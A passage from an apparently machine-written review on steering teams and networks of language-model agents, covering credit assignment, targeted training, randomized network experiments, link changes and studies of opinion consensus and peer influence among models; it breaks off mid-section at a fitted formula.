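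The survey lists MALT and ACC-Collab among these systems, though both end up training every agent. They are still useful here because both also tested teams with one untrained agent.

Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, trained a team of three: a generator drafts an answer, a verifier criticizes it and a refiner writes the final version. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then swapped each trained agent in turn for an untrained one:

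| Trained agents | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Common sense (CSQA) | Harder mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 90.50% | 81.50% | 57.25% |
| All but the generator | 87.00% | 78.75% | 54.25% |
| All but the verifier | 85.75% | 76.75% | 54.50% |
| All but the refiner | 86.25% | 75.50% | 55.25% |

Leaving the verifier untrained lowered scores the most in arithmetic, while the refiner mattered most in common sense and the generator in harder mathematics. Scores for the full team varied by about two points between runs, so some of this ordering may be due to chance. Still, the table gives no evidence that one role is always the best to train.

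In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) used an actor, which answers questions, and a critic, which comments on the answers. They trained the critic with the actor frozen, then the actor with the critic frozen. Afterwards they paired each trained agent with an untrained partner, using three small models and five benchmarks. The pair with the trained actor did better in nine of the fifteen comparisons, the pair with the trained critic in five, and one was a tie.

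As with prompts, changing every agent is not always an improvement. In six of the fifteen cases, a team with one trained agent beat the team with two, though in five of them the margin was below one point. In the sixth, Gemma-2 on a broad knowledge test, a trained critic and an untrained actor scored 56.6%, compared with 51.0% when both were trained.

### Giving credit to one agent for a team's result

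Training one agent in a team raises the credit assignment problem. The reward depends on what the whole team did, but only the trained agent learns from it, so that agent may be rewarded for a bad answer when its teammates made the run succeed anyway.

Motwani and colleagues handled this with a tree. For each question, the generator wrote three drafts, the verifier wrote three critiques of each draft, and the refiner wrote three answers from each critique, for 27 answers in all. A critique's value is the share of its answers that are correct, and a draft's value is the average value of its critiques. If a draft's three critiques lead to three, two and no correct answers, their values are 1, 0.67 and 0, and the draft's value is 0.56. The method labels this draft a good example to learn from because its value is above 0.5. Estornell and colleagues instead paused a conversation, prompted the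 agent towards or away from the right answer, and simulated another round several times to measure how much that response changed the team's accuracy.

Simpler rewards can be noisy or biased. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyzes systems in which several agents answer and a router sends out one of the answers. Giving every agent the same reward pushes each one in the right direction, but the signal is noisy because it includes random variation in the other agents' results. Rewarding only the selected agent is biased, because that agent learns to get selected even when this takes reward away from a competitor. The paper also proves that an agent in an interacting team has no fixed contribution, because its value depends on which other agents are in the team. The two redundant agents above are a simple case of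 this.

A more precise method is to replace one message and run the rest of the task again. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a team of two agents. A ranking of alternative messages based on four reruns per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on 16. Two separate rankings based on 16 reruns had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so four reruns worked almost as well as 16. A model trained on the same runs to predict a message's value reached only 0.29. The method is exact only if the shared record contains everything that later agents read, which would not be true if an agent had a private memory. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) adds that the method needs more computation as the length of the run and the number of messages grow.

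Other methods assign credit to whole agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent's contribution while holding the others fixed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, describes M-GRPO, which compares results across teams with different members and then separately credits the steps within each agent's work.

### Choosing the moment instead of the agent

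An agent that matters in one run may be irrelevant in the next, so always steering the same agents can waste effort. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, from October 2026, freezes all five agents of a question-answering team and trains only a supervisor that watches their handoffs. At each handoff, the supervisor first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about whether intervening would matter. It reasons at length only if the answer is a strong enough yes, and then either attaches guidance to the message or sends the message back for another attempt.

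The training measures effects directly by restarting earlier runs from points partway through, trying several interventions at each point, and letting the frozen team finish the task with and without them. A point's priority is the average size of the change in success rate, whether up or down. Suppose the team succeeds half the time when left alone, 80% of the time after one note, and 30% after another. The priority is then (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25. The quick judgment learns from many such comparisons where an intervention matters, and the slower reasoning learns to write notes like the first one.

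With training, an average of 2.67 interventions per task produced the 3.90-point gain reported earlier, or about 1.5 points per intervention. Intervening at every handoff took 6.00 interventions per task and produced a 5.34-point gain, or about 0.9 points per intervention. Despite the average gain at the lower frequency, scores fell on two sets of simpler questions, from 48.7 to 45.1 and from 46.0 to 43.7, while the score on one set of questions that require several searches rose from 38.8 to 50.6. An operator whose users mostly ask simple questions might be better off without the supervisor.

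This approach also suits partial access, because the supervisor needs to read and return messages but doesn't need access to any agent's prompt or weights. Eon could use a supervisor on the replies that Buzz receives from customers' agents.

### Testing a targeting rule

Attribution gives each agent its own score, but an operator may want to compare whole rules, such as "steer the hubs" and "steer two neighbours". The usual experiment, which changes half of the agents and compares them with the other half, fails when agents affect one another.

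Aronow and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cash-transfer trial in Kenya, in which half the households in some villages received about $400. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month, their neighbours $188, and households in villages without the program $217. Recipients were therefore $18 ahead of households in the villages without the program, and their neighbours were $29 behind. Average consumption was slightly lower in the program villages than elsewhere. Without data from the other villages, the $47 gap between recipients and their neighbours would have looked like a gain from the program.

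The remedy is to randomize whole copies of the system and leave some of them unsteered. Operators have an advantage because copies of a team of software agents, unlike villages, can be identical. If the copies share a memory, a database or a limited connection, they will affect one another too.

The earlier network has eight agents, with A, B, C and D in a cluster and a tail running through E and F to G and H. An operator who can steer two of them has 28 pairs to choose from. The operator could run 350 copies of the network, leaving 70 unsteered and steering each pair in ten. For each pair, the operator could then compare the other six agents' average contribution to a common pot with the same six agents' average in the unsteered copies.

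To measure spillover, the operator sorts the agents in every copy by exposure. Aronow and colleagues describe a scheme with four groups, based on whether an agent is steered and whether it has a steered neighbour. Agents with more links have steered neighbours more often. D is unsteered with at least one steered neighbour in 18 of the 28 pairs, but G in only 6. A simple average over exposed agents would therefore give most of the weight to well-connected ones. To correct for this, the operator weights each observation by the inverse of its probability, so each of D's observations counts 28/18 and each of G's counts 28/6.

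The same copies can also evaluate rules that the operator never ran. Chin and colleagues do this by giving each copy a weight:

w = (chance that the rule picks this target set) / (chance that the experiment picked it)

The estimate for the rule is the weighted average outcome, or the sum of w × y divided by the sum of w, where y is a copy's outcome. For the eight-agent experiment, the weights for three of the pairs would be as follows:

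| Rule | D and F | D and A | G and H | Steered copies the estimate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 280 |
| Nominated neighbours of random agents | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 156 |
| Two agents joined by a random link | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 100 |
| D and a random agent with three links | 7 | 7 | 0 | 40 |

The last column, the effective sample size, is (sum of w)² / (sum of w²). The more a rule concentrates on a few pairs, the fewer copies provide evidence about it. If outcomes vary between copies with a standard deviation of 0.15, the comparison between the D rule and the unsteered copies has a standard error of about 0.03. The experiment would then probably miss an effect smaller than 0.06.

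The operator should run the best of the 28 pairs again on new copies before trusting its score. Each pair has only ten copies and a standard error of 0.047, so even if all the pairs were equally good, the top one would score about 0.09 above average by chance. Lu and colleagues similarly tested their choices on 200 tasks they had not used for scoring.

Reweighting works only if the experiment could have picked every target set that the rule might pick. Chin and colleagues point out that the Malawi trial of pit planting fails this condition for most other rules, because each of its methods picked a fixed set of farmers in each village. Random target sets are more useful for evaluating rules proposed later.

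Seeding at random everywhere can also require fewer villages than a conventional trial. For networks from 150 Chinese villages with two seeds each, Chin and colleagues calculated that it would compare random and nominated seeds as precisely as a conventional trial in about 386 villages. The calculation assumes that the choice of seeds makes no difference, and the advantage shrinks as the number of seeds grows.

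The method's results on two completed trials went against the theory. In the Chinese villages, where the original researchers had promoted crop insurance to random farmers, nominated seeds would have lowered purchases by an estimated 4.4 percentage points (p = 0.10 in a randomization test). In the New Jersey schools, nominated seeds would have raised reports of conflict by 0.10 per student, from an average of 0.15 (p = 0.08).

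Neither result is strong. Nomination could not have produced the seeds in 67 of the 150 villages, and the estimate for that rule has an effective sample size of only about 28 villages. But Chin and colleagues' simulations on the village networks had predicted that nomination would help, so an operator who trusted them would have had no reason to run the test.

### Cost, updates and scale

One objection to measuring first is the expense. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, leave-one-out scores for new prompts cost an average of $20 per communication structure on WorkBench and $340 on BrowseComp-Plus, not counting the work of the optimizer. Shapley values cost $142 and $1,503, respectively. These sums are small for a company that runs the same team of agents every day, but they may exceed the benefit if the team handles only a few hundred requests.

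Asking a language model to imagine the removal is far cheaper. On BrowseComp-Plus, computing Shapley values this way cost about $5, compared with $1,417 for real removals. But the imagined results were often wrong. On PlanCraft, they didn't match the real outcome in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed. For BrowseComp-Plus workers with no contact, the model ranked the possible teams in nearly the reverse of their true order. A stronger judging model did not help, and GPT-5.4 often did worse than GPT-5-mini.

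Measurements can also go out of date when the underlying model changes. In Estornell and colleagues' experiments, training the actor was better on all five benchmarks with Llama-3, but training the critic was better on three with Mistral. A provider that updates or retires a model could therefore reverse the ranking. The operator should keep the test tasks and repeat the leave-one-out scores after every such change, which is another reason to prefer the score that takes less compute.

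Some interventions transfer to new models better than others. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* trained one supervisor with a Qwen model as the search agent, then used it unchanged with three models it had never supervised. Scores rose by 15.78 points with Llama 3.1 8B, 12.01 with Mistral 7B and 5.92 with Phi-4. Each test used a single search agent, so the supervisor may not transfer as well to a new team of agents.

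The objection about scale is harder to answer. Lu and colleagues' teams had at most six agents, and much of an agent's importance came from tools that few others had. A simulated society of a thousand similar agents would lack that source of importance. If each agent cost as much to run as on WorkBench, leave-one-out would cost roughly $660,000 for a thousand agents, about 33,000 times as much as for five, because there are more configurations and each contains more agents.

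The measurements might also be useless. An agent whose own behavior improves by 0.5 moves the mean of a thousand agents by 0.0005 if no other agent follows it, which is far too little to detect among normal variation. Below a critical mass, where greedy selection also fails, every agent would get the same score.

Measuring groups avoids part of this problem. If the thousand agents fall into ten groups, by role or by neighbourhood, the operator can steer one group at a time and needs only 11 configurations. The Owen value, one of the scores that Lu and colleagues compared, extends the Shapley value to agents in groups. Another substitute that takes less work is to measure how easily one model persuades another in two-agent conversations, though this leaves out the rest of the network.

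## The case for changing links instead of agents

Steering an agent requires access to it, whether it was chosen as a hub, at random, as part of a cluster or for having one of the largest measured effects. Changing a link requires only control over who reads whose messages, which an operator may have even for agents it doesn't own. Eon can't edit a customer's agent, for example, but it decides what Buzz sends to that agent and where the reply goes. Valente classed link changes as alteration.

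### When the budget should go to links

Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions: Targeting Agents or Targeting Links?*, ask how a planner should divide a budget between the two. As in Galeotti and colleagues' case of complements, each agent works harder when its neighbours do. In one version of the game, agents form their links beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the game, and agent i then chooses an effort

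aᵢ = bᵢ + pᵢ + ρ × (sum over the other agents j of Gᵢⱼ × aⱼ)

Here bᵢ is the effort agent i would make alone, pᵢ is what the planner pays it per unit of effort, Gᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to agent j, and ρ is the strength of spillovers. The planner can also pay agents to strengthen their links. Welfare can be any measure that rises with every agent's effort, such as total effort.

An example with two agents shows the trade-off. Let ρ = 1 and b = 0.2, so each agent's effort is 0.2/(1 − G). A small payment p per unit of effort raises total effort by 2p/(1 − G) and costs about 2p × 0.2/(1 − G). Each unit of money therefore buys five units of effort, however strong the link is. If the planner instead pays each agent x per unit of link strength, and this raises G by x, the cost is about 2xG and total effort rises by about 0.4x/(1 − G)².

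| Link strength G | Effort of each agent | Effort gained per unit of money spent on effort | Effort gained per unit of money spent on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 5 | 22 |

Stronger spillovers increase the effect of paying for effort, but they increase its cost by the same proportion. The cost of changing links stays modest as spillovers strengthen, while the effect grows very quickly. Dasaratha and Shah prove that in a well-connected network, the whole budget should go to links once spillovers are close to the point where effort would grow without limit. The theorem applies only near that point and only when the budget is very small.

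The advice reverses when agents choose their links with the game in mind. An agent then gains more from a link to a hard-working neighbour, so rewarding effort also strengthens links. Dasaratha and Shah show that paying for a link has the same effect on welfare as a particular pair of payments for the two agents' efforts, so the planner can choose whichever is cheaper. If agents value the link for its own sake or are indifferent to it, the planner should spend nothing on it. Paying for effort is cheaper in that case because a link subsidy also pays for link strength that would exist anyway. If agents dislike the link, a planner that rewards both agents' efforts should also pay for the link between them. The cost of forming links does not affect either conclusion.

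An operator who sets the message routes is closer to the fixed-link version, although the operator uses tokens and testing instead of subsidies. But the theory assumes that one agent's effort encourages effort from others. If agents free-ride on one another, a stronger link can lower total effort, and neither theorem applies.

### Ten agents and up to ninety links

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari tested link changes in November 2026 without altering any agent. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played for 20 rounds with identical prompts and no personas. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. A manager added one-way links at random, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. The manager's budget ranged from 0 to 90 links, with 90 being enough for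 every agent to see every other. The links stayed fixed after the first round, and the researchers ran each setting 12 times.

The scores below are total payoffs, with later rounds counting slightly less. In the guessing game, they are negative because they measure the distance from the target.

| Game | What the group needs | Score with no links | Score with 90 links | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
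| Discovery | Someone to pay for trying an unknown option that is better for everyone | 1,823 | 2,031 | +11% |
| Guessing | Ten guesses that add up to a hidden number | −8,640 | −5,665 | 34% less error |
| Stag hunt | All ten to choose the riskier, better-paid hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | +16% (no significant trend) |
| Public goods | Large gifts to a pot that multiplies them by five | 9,299 | 5,514 | −41% |
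| Threshold public goods | Gifts that reach a fixed total before the pot pays anything | 3,628 | 2,793 | −23% |
| Crowded bar | Most agents to go, but fewer than seven of the ten | 192 | 125 | −35% |

The public goods scores imply average gifts of about 13 tokens out of 20 with no links and 6 with all of them. The agents were copying one another. When the peers an agent could see had given one token more on average, its own gift tended to rise by 0.38 tokens from its previous one, while the gifts of peers it couldn't see made almost no difference. Copying mostly spread small gifts here, though in principle it could have spread generosity.

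Ilami and Heydari then held the number of links at 40 and compared four layouts. In the guessing game and the stag hunt, the layout made no significant difference, and in the discovery game the scores differed by less than 2%. It mattered in the other three:

| Game | No links | Hubs | Equal number of links each | Well mixed | Two clusters and a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 9,299 | 8,870 | 8,761 | 8,032 | 6,189 |
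| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 3,567 | 3,135 | 3,425 | 3,110 |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 163 | 124 | 151 | 110 |

No layout did better than having no links at all. The two clusters did worst in every row, 13 to 33% below the hubs. Clusters help a behavior take hold when it needs reinforcement, but this doesn't help an operator if the behavior is giving little. Ilami and Heydari favour this kind of explanation, but note that four layouts are too few to isolate which property of the clusters caused the poor results.

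I would not apply these numbers to another system, because they come from one small model and the researchers used pilot runs to choose payoffs under which information could make a difference. The experiment also had no steered agent. If the operator had made a few agents reliably generous and let the others see only those, the same copying might have raised contributions.

The content of the information agents see matters, as well as the amount. In *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents Using Adaptive Information Modulation*, Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024) had 20 agents running on Llama 3 70B play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After a round in which both had defected, the model cooperated 49% of the time. This rose to 100% when the prompt added that the agent and its neighbourhood had often cooperated in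 the past, and fell to 0% when it added that they had rarely cooperated. A manager trained to choose what each agent saw raised cooperation more than fixed rules did.

### Cutting links or adding cooperators

An experiment with people offers the most direct comparison between changing links and changing agents. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, put people in groups of 16 to play a public goods game for 30 rounds. Cooperating cost a player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. In most conditions, every player also had one extra neighbour, a simple program called a bot.

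| What the bots did | Players cooperating at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Cooperated and offered players a link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cooperated and offered random link changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Cooperated and offered players the chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

In two further conditions, the bots did not change any links. They either always cooperated, much like committed agents, or copied their neighbour's last move. Cooperation declined in both conditions, much as it did without bots. Sixteen committed cooperators therefore had almost no effect by example alone, but had a large effect when they also helped people leave defectors.

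Offering links to cooperators backfired because it gave defectors more people to exploit. But in a follow-up with a single bot, the same offer helped when the bot limited it to cooperators whose neighbours were all cooperating too. Each condition had only eight groups, and people may resent a defector in ways that language models do not.

*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) compared two kinds of defence against agents that push others toward extreme opinions. One assigned selected agents to argue back, and the other changed what agents saw, whom they were connected to or how active they were. The researchers judged the second kind more practical and effective, although neither returned polarization to its original level. Changing links can also limit the influence of an agent that the operator can't modify. In the simulated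 communities of *GraphWake* (2026), hiding the treated agents' posts from everyone else removed most of the effect on the group.

### When agents choose their own links

Agents who are placed together may not form the links the planner intended. Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013), in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy*, used past data from the US Air Force Academy to design squadrons that would help the weakest students, mainly by placing them with many students who had high verbal scores. They predicted that the weak students' grade point average would rise by 0.053, but it fell by 0.061 relative to that of students in ordinary squadrons (p = 0.055). Surveys suggested that this happened because the weak students formed study groups with one another within the new squadrons.

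Language-model agents can also change the links in their own network. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (July 2026), Zhang and Krishnamurthy let networks grow over 100 steps while agents answered questions or debated. When one agent offered another a message, the receiver decided how many tokens, how many further rounds and how much reasoning to devote to the link. When two models differed only in capability, the stronger one usually became more central. But roles could outweigh capability in debates, where proponents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became more central than opponents running on the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash.

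Part of this pattern was built in, because the program that arranged the meetings favoured whichever type of agent was already prominent. Still, which type became more prominent depended on the agents' own choices. When every agent ran on the same model, those prompted to explain became more central than those prompted to verify. This complicates steering by prompt, because a new prompt may change an agent's position as well as its behaviour.

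Suppose D explains things to A, B, C and E in the earlier network of eight agents, and the operator rewrites D's prompt to make it a strict verifier. A and B can get their explanations from C, so they stop exchanging messages with D. The table shows the average opinion of the other seven agents when one agent stays fixed at 1, using the Friedkin-Johnsen model with an anchor weight of 0.2 and priors of 0.

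| | Original links | After A and B drop D |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links, D | 4 | 2 |
| Number of links, C | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the others, D fixed at 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Average of the others, C fixed at 1 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

D is clearly the better target on the original map, but C is better after two links are dropped. D's betweenness is still 12, because every message between the cluster and the tail still passes through it, so an operator watching only that score would miss the change. If C drops its link to D as well, D's messages no longer reach the cluster, and the average falls to 0.16. Switching to C is also risky, because the same prompt might lead other agents to drop their links to C too.

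Some behaviors attract links instead. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) let eight agents keep, drop or add links while playing a game with the same payoffs as Shirado and Christakis's. Groups running on the more cooperative models, Mistral and Llama 3, tended to gain links, while groups running on Gemma 3, which cooperated less, lost them. These were small, older models, but the result suggests that an agent steered to be generous may keep its links more easily than one steered to be strict. In either case, the operator should map the links again after steering, or fix the important ones so that agents can't drop them.

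### What the operator must own and what it loses

An operator can change links when it owns the software that delivers the messages. Even then, agents may learn about one another through a shared database.

With that control, the operator can let an algorithm choose the links. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AgentPrune, which gives each link a probability of being on. It runs the team with random sets of links, raises the probability of those that appear in successful runs, and permanently drops the lowest-ranked links every few rounds of training, but it never removes an agent. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems via Causal Inference* (2026) instead blocks links and measures how the result changes, which is leave-one-out attribution for links. Scoring links this way takes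 more runs than scoring agents, because ten agents can have 90 one-way links. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers report the cost of the search and how many queries will reuse the resulting network.

Cutting a link also removes any useful information it carried. A verifier can't check an answer without seeing the evidence, and *TacoMAS* (2026), a system that edits its own network as it runs, may fix this by adding a channel from a productive searcher to the verifier. In Ilami and Heydari's discovery game, the group scored about 10% lower with no links than with all of them, because each agent had to find the better option for itself. In the public goods game, however, having no links gave the best result. An operator whose agents both share discoveries and draw on a common budget would do better to filter by content,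 passing on what agents have found but withholding how little they have contributed.

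## Does network position predict influence among language models?

Averaging models predict both how fast a group of agents will agree and what it will agree on. The second prediction makes hubs attractive targets for steering, because the best-connected agents' starting opinions should count most in the final consensus. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested both predictions in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* and found that their agents agreed at about the predicted speed but settled on a different opinion from the one predicted.

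### A consensus that centrality did not forecast

The study, from the 2026 ICASSP conference on signal processing, put 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a network, usually a random one with one-way links. The agents discussed one of eight topics, such as bitcoin, veganism or remote work, for 80 rounds. Each agent started with a random stance (for, neutral or against). Prompts told "self-confident" agents to give 80% of the weight to their own last message and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 60%, with the rest divided equally among their neighbours. Another model scored every message, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

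The groups reached near-agreement. Over 315 runs, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to an average of 0.083. But the DeGroot forecast, an average of the starting opinions weighted by each agent's centrality, had a root mean square error of 0.32 in predicting the final opinions. Its predicted outcome (for, neutral or against) was correct 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

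The topic determined the outcome instead. In 150 further runs, Yazici and colleagues started groups with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the bias was towards being in favour.

This is strong evidence against predicting a consensus from starting opinions, but weaker evidence about whether position predicts influence. If 20 agents with random stances have about equal weight, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.09 around the midpoint, so the forecast was nearly always close to neutral. Any tendency of the model to favor one side would make that forecast wrong. A more direct test would give one stance to the most central agents and the opposite stance to the rest.

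The links did matter for speed. In theory, disagreement halves every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix of attention weights. It is closer to 1 when the network is sparse or the agents mostly listen to themselves. A value of 0.8 gives 3.1 rounds and a value of 0.9 gives 6.6. The average halving times in 110 runs closely followed this curve.

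### A hub that kept its answer

Abedini and colleagues got a much better fit from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which adds fixed priors. They tested six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, in star networks and complete networks of four to eight agents. The agents worked on 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request. Over ten rounds of discussion, each agent reported a probability for every possible answer. One agent kept defending a wrong answer.

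The fitted model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in these probabilities, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only to data up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it explained 77% to 97%. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B were near the top of both ranges, and Ministral-3-14B, the smallest language model, was at the bottom. However, beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, which made the later rounds easier to predict.

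The comparison of positions is better evidence, because the researchers varied where the stubborn agent sat in the network. They counted the other agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions the group answered correctly when left alone. The last column below is calculated from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with an anchor weight of 0.35 chosen to match the hub result.

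| Position of the stubborn agent, among six | Measured share of others converted | Average shift the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Anywhere in a complete network | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The columns measure slightly different things, since one counts changed answers and the other averages opinions. The order is still the same in both, but the hub's measured advantage over a leaf is smaller than predicted.

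A star is also the most favourable case for a hub, because the hub is both the best-connected agent and the only one the leaves read. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly found that the performance of centralized teams depended more on the hub's competence than on the strength of the models around it. In a dense network, however, the readers of a well-connected agent also read many other agents.

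### How a shared prior can explain both results

These findings conflict only if agents have no lasting prior that keeps influencing their opinions. Suppose all 20 agents run on a model that leans against bitcoin, and each gives this shared prior a small anchor weight a in every round. The group's centrality-weighted average then moves towards the prior. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − a and the disagreement within the group by (1 − a) × |λ₂|.

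With a = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.9, disagreement halves in 5.5 rounds instead of 6.6, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. But over 80 rounds, the starting opinions lose 80% of their weight to the prior. The network mostly affects how fast the agents reach agreement, which is largely on the position set by the model's bias. Centrality still determines how the remaining 20% is divided among the agents, but its effect on the result would be small.

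This explanation is plausible, but Yazici and colleagues' experiment did not establish it because they did not fit a model with priors. The studies also differ in that every agent in theirs could drift, while the stubborn agent in Abedini and colleagues' networks held its position. Passaro and colleagues' naming game results fit the same account. The same word usually won regardless of the network in 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, but committed agents could overturn a convention most easily from the hubs.

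If the other agents share a strong prior, a new opening message will probably lose its effect wherever the operator places it. To benefit from a hub's position, the operator has to change the hub's messages in every round.

### The pull of a correct answer

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied whether a map of the links can also predict what each agent will say next. They used more than 10,000 communities, most of them with 32 agents. In the main experiments, every agent in a community ran on the same small model, either GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B. Each community spent eight rounds on either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement. Each link was either friendly or unfriendly, and agents received messages from the two kinds of link in separate inboxes.

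The researchers borrowed a model from the physics of magnets. In its simplest form, the probability that agent i gives the answer coded +1 is

P = σ(gᵢ + β × (sum of its neighbours' current answers))

where the other answer counts as −1, unfriendly neighbours count with the opposite sign, and σ converts any number into a probability. The term gᵢ is the agent's own leaning, which plays the part of a prior. The best version gave friendly and unfriendly links separate strengths.

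On new questions, this version predicted an agent's next answer with a balanced accuracy of 75 to 86%, compared with 50% for repeating the agent's last answer. A version that replaced each agent's neighbours with the average of the whole community scored 55 to 74%. When predicting all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone, the first version scored 63 to 76% and the community-average version scored 55 to 67%. In that eight-round test, the map added only about one point for Gemma on the mathematics problems.

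Part of the map's advantage may come from the labels on the links, since a community average can't distinguish friends from opponents. So the result shows that it matters whom an agent hears from, but not that agents with many links have more influence.

The correctness of an agent's answer also affected its influence. According to the fitted coefficients, a friendly neighbour with the correct answer to a mathematics problem had 11 to 17% more influence than one with the wrong answer. For Qwen, eight correct neighbours slightly outweighed nine incorrect ones. An operator therefore gains some influence by steering an agent towards a correct answer that others can check. But the advantage is modest, and Abedini and colleagues found that a stubborn hub with a wrong answer can overcome it.

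On political statements, which have no correct answer to draw the group toward, three of the four models tended to drift to the right. Runs with the same agents, links and question also often ended differently. An operator who sees an agent apparently win over a group in one run should therefore repeat the run before targeting that agent.

### The listener matters more than the speaker

The models at each end of a link can matter as much as the link itself. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured this one pair at a time with seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Two models independently classified a text as positive or negative, answered a yes-or-no question, or judged whether a remark was sarcastic. When they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation along with its own, then answered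 again. The researchers repeated each step ten times. A model that calls a remark sarcastic in two of ten tries on its own, and in eight of ten after reading its peer's response, has shifted by 0.6.

The shifts were large, above 0.5 for most pairs of the larger models. They depended more on the model being persuaded than on the model persuading it. Across models and tasks, susceptibility had a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for persuasiveness. These figures come from only four models on three tasks.

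Models that answered more consistently when working alone tended to be more susceptible to peers, with a rank correlation of 0.61 across all the models and tasks. Gemma 27B nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, yet it was the most susceptible model on every task, with average shifts of 0.78 to 0.89. To find the stubborn agents, an operator therefore has to show each one a peer that disagrees, rather than ask it the same question several times.

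Size did not reliably predict influence either. Small Gemma and Llama models influenced larger models in the same family about as much as the larger ones influenced them, or more, but small Qwen models did not. GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest of the four models in the main comparison, was both persuasive and hard to persuade on the sarcasm task. Its explanations seem to be the reason. When the researchers swapped the explanations, so that each model saw its own reasoning presented as its peer's, both GPT-OSS and Llama 70B still gave more weight to what GPT-OSS had written.

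A model's susceptibility can also depend on whether it sees its own earlier answer. Llama 70B moved Qwen 72B by 0.13 on sarcasm when Qwen could see its earlier answer and by 0.76 when it couldn't. Llama's susceptibility to Qwen was 0.53 either way. An operator could therefore make some agents less susceptible by keeping their previous answers in view, but would have to test this for each model.

Persuasion can also backfire and leave the listener more confident in its original answer. This happened in 7 to 15% of cases on average, depending on the task, and in more than 40% for some pairs. If an agent's readers react this way, steering that agent could move them in the wrong direction. The persuader may also shift toward the listener's position. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) paired GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with each as the persuader in turn, and found that whether this shift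 occurred depended on the models.

Laustsen and colleagues tested single exchanges between compressed versions of open models, so their numbers may not carry over to long discussions or to the largest commercial models. Size clearly did matter in one longer-running setting. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a naming game with 24 agents, mixing three models from one family at a time. Each agent began with a memory full of its own model's label, a meaningless string of letters, and any agent could meet any other. In all seven families, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. When only two models played, the larger one won 67 to 83% of the time. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of their games, with no clear favourite.

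The larger models seem to win because they change their labels less readily. Minegishi and colleagues estimate that a larger model more reliably repeats the most common label in its memory, so a few contrary messages have less effect on what it says. This agrees with the pairwise finding that the listener matters most. The agents in this game exchanged only labels, whereas Laustsen and colleagues' models gave reasons, which let a small model win with a good explanation. The game also shows that agents can differ in influence even when they all have the same network position.

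### How far a changed value travels

Susceptibility also varies with the subject. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured it for 56 human values, such as self-discipline and preserving one's public image. They asked agents ten yes-or-no questions about each value and had a judging model score the responses from 0 to 10. An agent first read five other agents' responses, some of which the researchers had slanted towards or against the value. They then fitted a line:

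agent's score = β × (average score of what it read) + c

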